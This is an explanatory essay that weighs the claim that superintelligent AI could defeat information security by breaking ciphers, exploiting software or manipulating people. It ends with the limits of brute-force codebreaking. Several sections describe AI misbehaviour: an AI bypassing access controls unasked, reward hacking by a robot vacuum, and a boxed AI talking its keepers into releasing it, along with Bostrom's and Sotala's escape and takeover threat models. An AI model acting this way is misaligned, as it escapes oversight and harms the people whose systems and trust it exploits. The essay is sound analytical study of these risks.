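# Superintelligent AI as a threat to information security: breaking codes and manipulating people

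## What information security protects, and what the claim says

Information assurance is the practice of keeping information confidential, unaltered, available and attributable to its true source. Banks, hospitals, armies and anyone with a phone depend on it. Some people worry that advanced artificial intelligence could defeat these protections by breaking the ciphers that hide our messages, finding flaws in the software around them, or deceiving the people who hold the keys. A related worry is that it could talk people into harming themselves. These worries involve several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others, and some vocabulary from security engineering helps to distinguish them.

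### The five properties

The usual definition comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computer security standards for the US government, reproduces it in its online glossary under *information assurance*. The definition lists five properties: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authentication and non-repudiation. It also includes detecting an attack, reacting to it and restoring the system afterwards, so a bank that lets an intruder in but recovers within the hour has only partly failed.

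Suppose that Ana uses her bank's app to send $1,000 in rent to her landlord.

Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the information. If it fails, a stranger learns what Ana pays, to whom, and how much she has left. The money still arrives, and she may never find out that someone saw her information.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without authority. NIST's 2017 primer *An Introduction to Information Security* gives the example of an amount changed from $1,000 to $10,000. It points out that a person who looks at the altered figure may have no way of knowing what the right one was. Simple error-checking codes that catch accidental garbling don't help either, because an attacker who can rewrite the amount can rewrite the code to match.

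Availability means timely and reliable access. It fails when the app is down on the day the rent is due and Ana can't pay, even though nobody has read or changed anything.

Authentication means verifying who or what is at the other end of a connection. It fails when a thief logs in as Ana and sends her money to himself, even if nobody reads, alters or delays his order on its way to the bank.

Non-repudiation, the least intuitive of the five, means that neither side of an exchange can later deny it. Ana might send the rent, then tell the bank that she never did and ask for the money back, or the bank might receive her order and deny it. NIST describes the property as proof of delivery for the sender and proof of the sender's identity for the recipient. It differs from authentication in who needs convincing. Authentication has to convince the bank, while non-repudiation requires evidence that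 would convince a judge. *Non-repudiation*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, describes this outsider as a third party who was absent at the time and trusts neither side.

Other official lists are shorter. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, which defines information security for federal agencies, lists only integrity, confidentiality and availability, and includes authenticity and non-repudiation under integrity. The US Defense Department has replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity". These differences matter little, though the longer list has the advantage of giving impersonation its own entry.

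### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher is a method of encrypting data with a key. Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into an unintelligible form (ciphertext), and decryption reverses this. The key is a value, in practice a long string of bits, that determines how the method operates. The method itself can be public, so the secrecy has to come from the key. For example, anyone may read the specification of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

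Once Ana's app has encrypted her order, the ciphertext needs no protection against disclosure, as NIST notes. She can send it over a café's wireless network, and it doesn't matter who records it as long as the cipher is sound and the key stays secret.

AES is a secret-key cipher, so both ends use the same key and must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key by using a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message to the bank with the bank's public key, and only the matching private key, which the bank never gives out, will decrypt it.

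A digital signature uses such a pair for a different purpose. Ana's app computes a short digest of her order, called a hash, and applies her private key to it. Anyone who has her public key can check the result. If somebody changes $1,000 to $10,000 in the order, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

The signature also gives the judge evidence that a shared secret key can't provide on its own. With a shared key, Ana's app could attach a code to the order that only a holder of the key can produce, and the bank would have good reason to believe that the order came from her. But the bank holds the same key and could have produced the same code. NIST therefore describes this arrangement as assuming that the two parties trust each other. With a signature, only Ana should have the private key.

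### Vulnerabilities, exploits and threat models

All of this runs as software, and software has errors. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and many people who can find a flaw can't exploit it. NIST also counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities. A bank whose help desk resets the password of any caller who knows the customer's birthday has a vulnerability even if its programmers have made no mistakes.

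Whether a system counts as secure depends on its threat model, a statement of what its designers assume an attacker knows, can do and wants. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out a standard threat model for the internet on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Under this model, as Arkko quotes it in a later IETF document, the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, but the computers themselves have not been compromised. The guidelines describe protection as extraordinarily difficult once an attacker has taken over one of the computers, although a well-designed protocol can limit the damage.

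So encryption protects Ana against whoever runs the café's network, but not against a malicious program on her phone that reads the order before the app encrypts it. An attacker can still attack the phone even though the threat model doesn't cover it.

A participant in the IETF discussion *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution* quoted the guidelines on what a threat model should contain. Among the attacker's resources, they mention information, computing capability and control, but not ingenuity. Presumably designers could leave it out because every attacker was human, and the best attackers were about as clever as the best defenders. The worry about superintelligence amounts to a new threat model, in which the attacker can out-think everyone who built the system.

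### Superintelligence, general and narrow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive abilities "in virtually all domains of interest". Those domains include mathematics, programming and dealing with people. A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, and neither would a program that surpassed humans only at hacking.

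Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) want a separate term for that last case. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, they use "cybersecurity superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all the disciplines of security work, in every industry and under realistic conditions, where the attacker sees only part of the system and the defenders adapt. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which has its own AI models for security, so their announcements of progress towards this threshold deserve some caution. But the concept is useful, and they make a good point that speed is not enough, because a system can think thousands of times faster than a human expert and still reason like one. They reserve the term for systems that also surpass people in strategy.

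Even "superhuman at hacking" is a coarse description, because a machine's abilities can be uneven within a single field. In the company's own comparison on 54 security puzzles, its 2025 system finished the forensics tasks more than 900 times faster than human experts but took about twice as long as they did on the cryptography tasks. These are a vendor's figures for an old system and are not a guide to what current models can do.

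The difference between the general and the narrow notion affects what the evidence can show. A system that finds software flaws better than any human might still be mediocre at mathematics and bad at lying, so its successes would be evidence about software but only weak evidence about ciphers or con tricks. Under Bostrom's general notion, a superintelligence is better than humans at codebreaking and persuasion by definition, which makes the claim look better supported than it is. A cipher's difficulty is fixed, and an intellect far better than ours at attacking it could still fail. Nobody has yet built a system that researchers agree is superintelligent, so results from present models are evidence about the claim but can't settle it.

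### Two theses

The claim is best treated as two theses. The technical thesis is that a sufficiently capable AI could break the protections on information by attacking either the mathematics or the software and hardware. The human thesis is that such an AI could induce people to act against their own interests or safety, for example by giving away a password, paying a fraudster or, at the extreme, harming themselves.

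It is tempting to treat the human thesis as a special case of the technical one, with the human as one more component that has a vulnerability. Sometimes this works. If a caller tricks Ana into reading out her login code and then empties her account, authentication has failed, and the trick was just the means. But suppose that the caller persuades her to send him the money herself. Her order is then confidential, unaltered and on time. It really does come from her, and her signature on it would satisfy any judge. All five properties hold and she has still lost her savings. Self-harm is further still from anything that a security engineer would recognize as a breach, since there may be no protected information involved at all. (Whether the influence in such cases is persuasion or manipulation is a separate matter.)

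Both theses also have a modest and an ambitious form, and people who argue about them often have different forms in mind. The modest technical thesis is that AI could break into many of the systems we rely on. Human attackers already break into some of them, so this is mostly a claim about how many, how fast and how cheaply. The ambitious technical thesis is that no protection would hold, not even a well-chosen cipher implemented without error. The modest human thesis is that AI could deceive some people some of the time, as human swindlers already do. The ambitious one is that AI could talk anyone into anything, which takes a much stronger argument to show. Evidence for the modest forms keeps accumulating, but it does little to support the ambitious ones.

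### Capability, propensity and misuse

Three questions about any given AI system tend to run together in public discussion.

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries. For example, could it find a flaw in the software of Ana's bank and write an exploit for it? To find out, evaluators give the model the task outright, preferably with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could carry out the attack. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

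Another question is what the system tends to do unasked (its propensity). For example, a system given an ordinary job, such as reconciling the bank's accounts, may find that it lacks a permission it needs. It could stop and ask, or it could look for a way around the access controls. To test this, evaluators have to set up situations where breaking in would be useful but nobody has suggested it, because a model told to break in is no longer acting unasked.

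Misuse concerns what people can do with the system. A test for it should account for the safeguards a thief has to get past, his skill and money, and what he could have done without AI. A modest model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards might do more harm in criminal hands than a far more capable one behind good controls.

Capability sets a rough upper limit on the other two, which is why so much testing goes into it, but it doesn't determine them. A report that a model broke into a simulated bank when told to is evidence of capability, but not evidence that the model would try to rob banks without being told to. Good behaviour in everyday use is also not evidence that a model would be harmless in the hands of a determined criminal.

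### Four routes past a lock

There are four broadly different ways for an attacker to get at something that a cipher protects.

1. Break the mathematics. The attacker finds a weakness in the cryptographic scheme itself and recovers Ana's order, or forges her signature, without having her key. The search for such weaknesses is cryptanalysis. A serious success would expose everyone who uses the scheme, however careful they are.
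2. Break the implementation. The scheme is sound, but the program or device that carries it out is not. The app might leave an unencrypted copy of the order in the phone's memory, for instance. NIST warns that cryptography works properly only if the module that contains it has a secure design, a secure implementation and secure use.
3. Steal or guess the key. Everything works as intended, and the attacker simply has the key or the password that unlocks it. NIST makes the security of encrypted information depend directly on how well its owners protect their keys. Its primer also describes maintenance accounts that leave the factory with preset, widely known passwords, which nobody needs superhuman intelligence to guess. Trying every possible key is the extreme version of this route, and against a modern cipher it is hopeless for reasons that have to do with arithmetic.
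4. Deceive the keyholder. The attacker gets Ana, or someone at her bank, to open the lock for him. Phishing is the familiar example: a fraudulent email or website poses as a legitimate business and asks for account details. NIST reports that people often regard users as the weakest link in securing a system, puts this down to users not knowing how their actions affect security, and prescribes training. That diagnosis may not carry over to an attacker who is much better at deception than the trainers are.

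Real attacks mix these, since an attacker has no reason to prefer an elegant method to an easier one. An intruder might send a convincing email to a bank clerk, use a flaw in the clerk's computer to reach a server, and copy a private key from a file there. He can then read messages that the bank encrypted correctly. A newspaper might report that he broke the bank's encryption, although he never attacked the mathematics. A report that an AI has "broken encryption" may be wrong in the same way. NIST's primer states that cryptography alone can't meet any organization's information assurance needs and must be combined with other security measures.

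Attacks on availability fall partly outside the scheme. An attacker can stop Ana from paying her rent by flooding the bank's servers with junk traffic until the app stops responding, which doesn't require getting past a lock.

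## The argument that a superintelligence could defeat security

The idea that a superintelligence could defeat our security began as one step in a larger argument about whether such a machine could take over the world. The people who made that argument had little reason to discuss particular ciphers or banks. Knowing where the idea came from and spelling out what it assumes help us judge it on its own.

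### Where the argument comes from

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the boldest version of the claim that a superintelligence could defeat security by manipulating people. Others wanted to keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer that could communicate only with its programmers, by text. Yudkowsky replied that humans are not secure, and that a mind faster and better than ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He argued that resolving in advance to say no would not protect a person, because the AI would make them want to say yes. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that the right words exist for every listener and that the AI could find them.

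Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in private online chats with people who had resolved to keep it confined, and in three of five games he persuaded the other player to release it. The players published the outcomes but no transcripts, so the games are weak evidence about persuasion by anyone, let alone by a machine. Yudkowsky calls such results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats hacking and manipulation more systematically, as two of six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the six as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking would let the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and social manipulation would win it supporters.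 Either might let it escape human control. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were very good at AI research, it could build the other skills itself.

For Bostrom, an AI has a superpower only if its skill exceeds, by a wide margin, the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that could beat any single security team in the world would not have the hacking superpower if all the teams together could stop it. Bostrom also uses the superpowers to argue for a conclusion about human extinction. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, states the relevant premise, that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. A superintelligence could have those means even if it could not break some ciphers.

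Sotala later argued, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, that an AI could be catastrophic with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, social manipulation or biological warfare. These might emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. His summary of that chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at one of these to be dangerous, and points out that the answer depends on how good the defences are at the time. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is enough for complete world domination, but Sotala also uses a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI would need far less than either to empty the accounts at Ana's bank.

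### Hacking beyond computers

The security technologist Bruce Schneier reached a similar worry without assuming superintelligence. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules at the expense of some other part of the system. By this definition, tax codes and sports can be hacked as well as computers. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which moved corporate profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax, was a hack of three countries' laws at once. The first hockey player to curve his stick hacked the sport. People also have exploitable habits of mind, and Schneier regards social engineering as a hack of trust and authority more than of computers.

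Computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking, and Schneier expects AI to push all three much further. Our ways of closing loopholes evolved to deal with the ones humans find. He points out that it can be hard to tell whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authorities should close a tax loophole, and that closing it can then take years. Institutions that slow could not cope with an AI that found hundreds of usable loopholes in a week.

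Most of this falls outside information assurance, since a company that uses a tax loophole leaves all five properties of its tax return intact. But security procedures are also systems of rules. If a help desk's rules let it reset a password for anyone who knows the customer's birthday, an attacker can get the password reset without the help desk breaking any rule. An AI that is good at finding unintended uses of a tax code might well be good at finding weaknesses like this too.

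### The argument in five premises

No single author states the argument in quite this form, but its parts are all in this literature.

1. Most security rests on the limited skill of attackers and on human judgement.
2. Both of these protections weaken as the attacker's ability grows.
3. AI could come to far exceed the best human attackers.
4. Such an AI would have enough access, time and computing power to attack.
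5. The AI, or someone directing it, would want to attack.

The first four premises imply that an AI could defeat much of our security, and the fifth is needed to conclude that one would. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Security that does not depend on the attacker

Much of security depends on the limits of attackers' skill. Schneier writes that modern applications generally have hundreds if not thousands of bugs, most of them so obscure that nobody runs into them. A flaw in a bank's server does no harm until somebody finds it. A help desk clerk stops an impostor when she notices the impostor's mistake.

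Some protections, though, don't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. A bank can't leak a record that it never kept. Some encryption methods produce ciphertext that contains no information about the message's content, so no amount of thought or computing power could recover the message from the ciphertext alone. These cases would refute the first premise if it said "all security".

It is only a claim about "most" protections, and the usual reply is that the exceptions are surrounded by weaker protections. Ana's order has to exist in readable form on her phone and on the bank's server, where ordinary software and ordinary people protect it. This reply seems right about whole systems. But an AI that beats a system may have done so by going around its strongest part, so the ambitious technical thesis, that no protection would hold, needs more support than this argument provides.

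Schneier makes the bolder claim that every system will always have exploitable flaws. He supports it by analogy with the mathematician Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. The analogy is loose. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. That does not imply that every computer system has an exploitable flaw, and a program that does one small job may have none.

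### Defenders with the same tools

The second premise is obvious only if defences stay the same as attackers improve, and defenders would have AI too. Schneier imagines a software company using AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before release. For software, he expects this to favour the defence in the long run. Under Bostrom's definition, an attacker whose AI is no better than everyone else's has no superpower, because the attacker has to outmatch the "rest of civilization", which includes the defenders' AIs.

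One reply is that defenders' long-run advantage may come too late. Much of the old code still in use can't be patched, so Schneier expects a dangerous transition in which attackers use the new tools against it. Another reply is that defenders might not have the same tools. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a school of thought that expects AI to take over AI research itself. On this view, a small lead would keep growing until nobody could catch up, and the leader's opponents would have to defend themselves with much weaker systems.

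Human judgement is harder to upgrade than software. The bank can patch its server overnight, but Ana will be about as easy to fool next year as she is now. Schneier suggests that an AI on her phone might warn her that a caller is manipulating her, but says we don't know enough to predict whether this would work. The premise should therefore be that protections weaken as the attacker's ability grows *relative to the defender's*, and whether it will grow in that way is a separate dispute.

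### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Bostrom opens his chapter on superpowers by claiming that humans dominate the earth because their cognitive abilities are slightly greater than other animals'. If so, a much larger increase ought to bring much more power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Brain size and complexity increased much more before humans appeared than in the step that produced us, and the earlier increase had no such effect. People who worry about superintelligence imagine that it will compare to us as a man does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have enormously bigger brains than mice but haven't taken control of them.

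A participant in the reading group also argued that humans 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but had very little of our power, most of which came from writing, standardized languages and accumulated knowledge.

Security could easily show diminishing returns of this kind. Once an attacker has found every flaw in a small program, more intelligence won't help him find another. A clerk told never to reset passwords by telephone may refuse a brilliant liar as readily as a clumsy one.

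However, the third premise only requires AI to get well past the best human attackers, even if the benefits of greater intelligence eventually run out. People are probably not close to that limit. We get tired and read slowly, and it takes decades to train an expert. Software has none of these limits, and anyone with enough hardware can run a thousand copies of it. The point about accumulated knowledge also supports the premise, since an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

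On this basis, Schneier guessed in 2021 that AI would routinely beat human teams in hacking contests in less than a decade. He reasoned that the machines would improve every year while the people stayed much the same. In 2016, a system called Mayhem had won a hacking contest between automated systems held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but then came last in a contest against human teams. Schneier's reasoning doesn't depend on that defeat, which is now only of historical interest.

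Experts disagree sharply about this, and Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three "doctrines". According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds a superintelligence will be able to neutralize everyone else's defences, perhaps partly through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. According to the extinction doctrine, a superintelligence will have the same overwhelming capability, but humans will lose control of it. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human jobs without bringing radically new capabilities that overturn the existing order. Someone who holds this last view could accept that AI will be very good at breaking into computer systems and still reject the stronger versions of the third premise.

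### Access, time and computing power

Even with a perfect plan, an attacker has to learn what software a bank runs, try things out and see whether they worked. Schneier makes a similar point about hacking by AI in general. Before an AI can look for a hack, someone has to put the rules in a form that a computer can process, give the AI a goal and provide feedback on how well it is doing. He therefore expected financial systems to be among the first targets, and sports and legislatures to be safe for much longer.

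The two theses differ by this standard. An attacker who can get a copy of a program can test it in private as often as he likes, and when it crashes, he knows at once that he has found a bug. He can't do this with the clerk at Ana's bank, because every failed call may make her more suspicious and he can't start over as if it had never happened. A machine that talks to millions of people could still learn what works on average, which is enough for large-scale fraud but not for persuading one particular person on demand.

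Attackers rarely start with all the access they need. Schneier describes how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in a web portal for consumer complaints. From there they reached other parts of the network, found usernames and passwords that opened still more of it, and over four months downloaded the personal information of 147 million people. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes Bostrom, who defines an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from whatever actuators it "initially has access" to. The word "initially" matters because a clever enough program could use a little access to get more, as the Equifax intruders did.

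This reply can become circular. If the AI gets its access and computing power by hacking, the reply assumes that it can already defeat some security, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The reply works only if there is an easy first step, such as the complaints portal, and a path from there to harder targets. Good network designers try to remove such paths.

People might also give an AI access voluntarily. Sotala lists reasons why the owners of an advanced AI might set it free or put it in charge of something valuable: commercial pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, for instance when they are close to death anyway. Even an officially confined AI can be in control, for example if it only advises a company but its advice has never been wrong and no manager wants to risk his job by ignoring it. This is probably the best reply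 to the access objection, because it depends on ordinary human behaviour rather than feats of intelligence by the AI.

### Motive

A system that could rob a bank would not necessarily want to. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that an intelligent system's abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so we can't infer from its intelligence that it will be hostile or kind.

His argument for expecting trouble anyway is "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different final goals share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI that only wanted to settle a mathematical conjecture could still have a use for the bank's computers. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, retell Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible comes to see humans as an obstacle. They stress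 that an AI with only some of the superpowers could still do substantial damage while pursuing a goal with no moral constraints. The argument is plausible for a system that pursues one goal without limit, but much weaker for one that does its assigned job and then stops.

An AI may also break a rule without a real motive. Schneier describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on its back. A more capable system that an employer rewards for finishing tasks quickly might similarly bypass an access control.

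The simplest reason a superintelligence might attack security is that a person wants it to. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organizations that might deliberately create a malevolent AI, including armies, governments, corporations, criminals and doomsday cults. Some entries are speculative, such as unethical AI safety researchers seeking funding, but criminals would clearly want an AI that helped them steal. Schneier expects powerful interests to direct most AI hacking for their own profit.

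If people direct the attack, the argument also assumes that the AI obeys them. The dominance and extinction doctrines differ on whether it would, but the fifth premise can hold either way. If people keep control of a superintelligence, some of them may use it to attack, and if they lose control, its own goals may lead it to attack. The premise fails only if the AI's goals are harmless and its safeguards or owners turn away everyone who would misuse it.

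### Why one route is enough

Sotala wrote about "disjunctive" scenarios because he thought critics had a fair complaint about the standard story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. The story contains many specific details, and each one makes the whole less likely. He answered that disaster could happen in many different ways. If any one of A, B or C would be enough to cause it, showing that A is unlikely does little to rule it out.

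Attacks on information have this structure. An intruder who wants Ana's bank records can exploit a flaw in the software or deceive an employee, and he needs only one of these to work. Suppose the software attack has a 0.3 probability of success, the deception has a 0.4 probability, and the two are independent. Both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.58. The intruder is therefore more likely than not to get the records, even though each attack would probably fail on its own.

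The two routes are probably not independent, because the same AI would be attempting both. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very capable. If it does, the software route succeeds with probability 0.6 and the deception route with probability 0.8. If it doesn't, both fail. Averaged over the two cases, the routes still succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.46. In the extreme case, where the software route works only when deception would also have worked, that probability drops to 0.4 and the software route adds nothing.

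Whether the routes are independent matters more as the list gets longer. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance could be as low as 10%. Someone who keeps adding routes and treats them as independent can bring the estimated chance as close to 100% as they like.

Dependence can also raise the risk. A bank with a fixed budget may protect its software by neglecting staff training, so that one route tends to be open when the other is closed. If the two routes never succeeded together, the chance in the first example would be 0.7. One route can also help another. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to gain far more. On a smaller scale,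 a stolen password and a flaw in the server may each be useless to an intruder without the other. Adding up the chances of separate routes leaves out attacks that combine them.

The five premises, by contrast, must all be true. Someone who gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a probability of about 0.33. The many possible routes make the fourth premise easier to believe, since at least one route is more likely to work than any particular route, but they don't make the third or fifth easier to believe.

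## What intelligence can and cannot do against a cipher

How much a cleverer attacker gains against a cipher depends on why the cipher is hard to break. Some ciphertexts contain no information about the message. Most do contain some, but trying every key to recover the message would take far too long. For nearly all ciphers in use, there might be a quicker method that nobody has found yet, and a superintelligence might find it.

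### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out when a ciphertext gives nothing away. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a course chapter on his work, traces the theory to a Bell Labs memorandum that circulated among a few cleared researchers in September 1945. He published it in 1949. His condition for perfect secrecy is

P(M|C) = P(M)

where M is the message and C is the ciphertext. In words, seeing the ciphertext should not change the probability that an eavesdropper gives to any message.

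A method called the one-time pad meets this condition. Suppose Ana and her bank agree on four instructions of two bits each: 00 for "pay", 01 for "wait", 10 for "cancel" and 11 for "call me". They have met and shared a key of two random bits, which they will use only once. Each of the four possible keys has a probability of 1/4. To encrypt, Ana's app compares the message with the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The bank compares the ciphertext with the key in the same way to get the message back.

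An eavesdropper sees the ciphertext 10. If the message was "pay", the key must have been 10. If it was "wait", the key was 11, for "cancel" it was 00, and for "call me" it was 01. Exactly one key fits each message, so P(C|M) = 1/4 whatever Ana said, and therefore P(C) = 1/4 as well. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M|C) = P(C|M) × P(M) / P(C) = (1/4) × P(M) / (1/4) = P(M).

If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that there was a 70% chance of "pay", he should still think so. For a message of n bits, the proof is the same with 1/2^n in place of 1/4.

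So even a superintelligence cannot read the message from the ciphertext alone. Trying every key only produces a list of every possible message, with no way to tell which is the right one. A superintelligence might guess correctly that Ana is paying because the rent is due, but it could have guessed that without intercepting anything.

This guarantee covers confidentiality but not integrity. An attacker who flips the first bit of the ciphertext turns "pay" into "cancel" without knowing the key. Shannon also proved that the guarantee requires a key at least as long as everything it protects, so Ana needs a safe way to share that much key. That is why banks use ciphers like AES, where a 128-bit key can protect gigabytes. But with a key that short, almost certainly only one key will turn the ciphertext of any reasonably long message into something sensible, so an attacker with unlimited computing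 power could find that key and recognize it.

### Trying every key

Real attackers have limited computing power. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) describes computational security in terms of the number of operations the best algorithm needs to break a system. Cryptographers can rarely prove that an algorithm is the best, so they use the best *known* attack and express the number of operations it needs as a power of two. A security level of 128 bits means about 2^128 operations.

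The smallest version of AES has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. Suppose an attacker can test 10^19 keys a second, which would take fifty billion processors that each test a key every five nanoseconds. Testing every key would take 3.4 × 10^19 seconds, or about a trillion years. On average the attacker would find the right key halfway through, after about 500 billion years, while the universe is about 14 billion years old. If a superintelligence designed processors a thousand times faster, a full search would still take about a billion years.

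A similar calculation applies to energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If the computer erases only one bit per key, trying 2^128 keys takes about 10^18 joules, roughly the electricity Britain uses in a year. A government could buy that much electricity, so a 128-bit key is safe mainly because the search would take too long and because real computers use vastly more energy per key than Landauer's minimum.

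Trying all 2^256 possible values of a 256-bit key would take at least about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, or 1.2 × 10^44 over a lifetime of ten billion years, so the attacker would need the entire lifetime output of nearly three trillion suns. In *The Doghouse*, Schneier repeats a version of this argument from his 1996 textbook, in which the computer runs at the temperature of deep space. Cooling it that far reduces the energy needed by a factor of only about a hundred. He concludes that nobody will search through 256-bit keys until computers are "built from something other than matter".

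That is slightly too strong, because the calculation assumes that the computer works irreversibly. On a cryptography mailing list in 2001, a participant who signed himself Ian correctly objected that reversible computing gets around Schneier's limit. An operation is logically reversible if its input can be worked out from its output, so adding 1 to a counter is reversible but wiping the counter is not. Landauer's minimum applies only to irreversible steps, and Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a suitable mechanism could in principle carry out reversible ones without generating any extra entropy. Landauer's principle is somewhat controversial. According to the review *Maxwell's Demon* (2026), critics say that it has no independent proof and that some arguments for it assume the second law of thermodynamics, which they are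 supposed to defend. Bennett accepts that it is more or less a restatement of the second law, but still finds it useful.

So the energy figures apply to computers like ours, not to every machine that physics allows. A reversible computer would still have to try the keys, and at the same speed that would take a trillion years for a 128-bit key.

Defenders can also lengthen the key, and greater intelligence can't do much to offset the extra work this creates for an attacker searching for it. By Schneier's figures, AES is about 40% slower with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit key, but searching for the key takes 2^128 times as much work.

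### Why nobody can rule out a shortcut

All of this assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one at a time. Nobody has proved this for AES or any other everyday cipher that relies on short keys. We believe these ciphers are secure because many capable people have tried to break them and failed, which is good evidence that human cryptanalysts can't break them but weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't.

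A proof would have to settle some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. The best known is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. Finding a key looks like an NP problem. An attacker who has a message and its ciphertext can instantly test any proposed key, but that doesn't help him come up with the right one.

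If P equals NP, whatever is easy to check is also easy to find. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, a set of lecture notes, shows why this would be fatal to ciphers with short keys. Take any function f that is easy to compute and any output y. Checking whether an input x gives f(x) = y is easy, so finding such an x would be easy as well. (The one-time pad would survive because an attacker has no way to check a guess.)

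Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but proving it would not be enough for cryptography. A proof would show that some cases of some problems are hard, whereas a bank needs almost every key to be hard to find. The bank must also be able to create a hard problem together with its solution, so that it can decrypt Ana's messages itself. Cryptography therefore needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

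### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorts the possibilities into five worlds, and no proof has ruled any of them out as ours. He illustrates them with Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class afterwards.

| World | What is true there | Secret-key ciphers and signatures | Public-key encryption |
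|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding them is also hard | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |

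In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. In Minicrypt, he can set problems that he can solve and Gauss cannot. In Cryptomania, he and his favourite pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and still agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

Life in Minicrypt would be inconvenient but not disastrous. If Ana had collected a short key from her branch, she could talk privately with her bank for the rest of her life. She could also sign her orders, because signatures need only one-way functions. But her phone couldn't open a private connection to a shop it had never dealt with. Much of the web now relies on such connections. Someone would first have to deliver a key by a safe route, perhaps on a card in the post.

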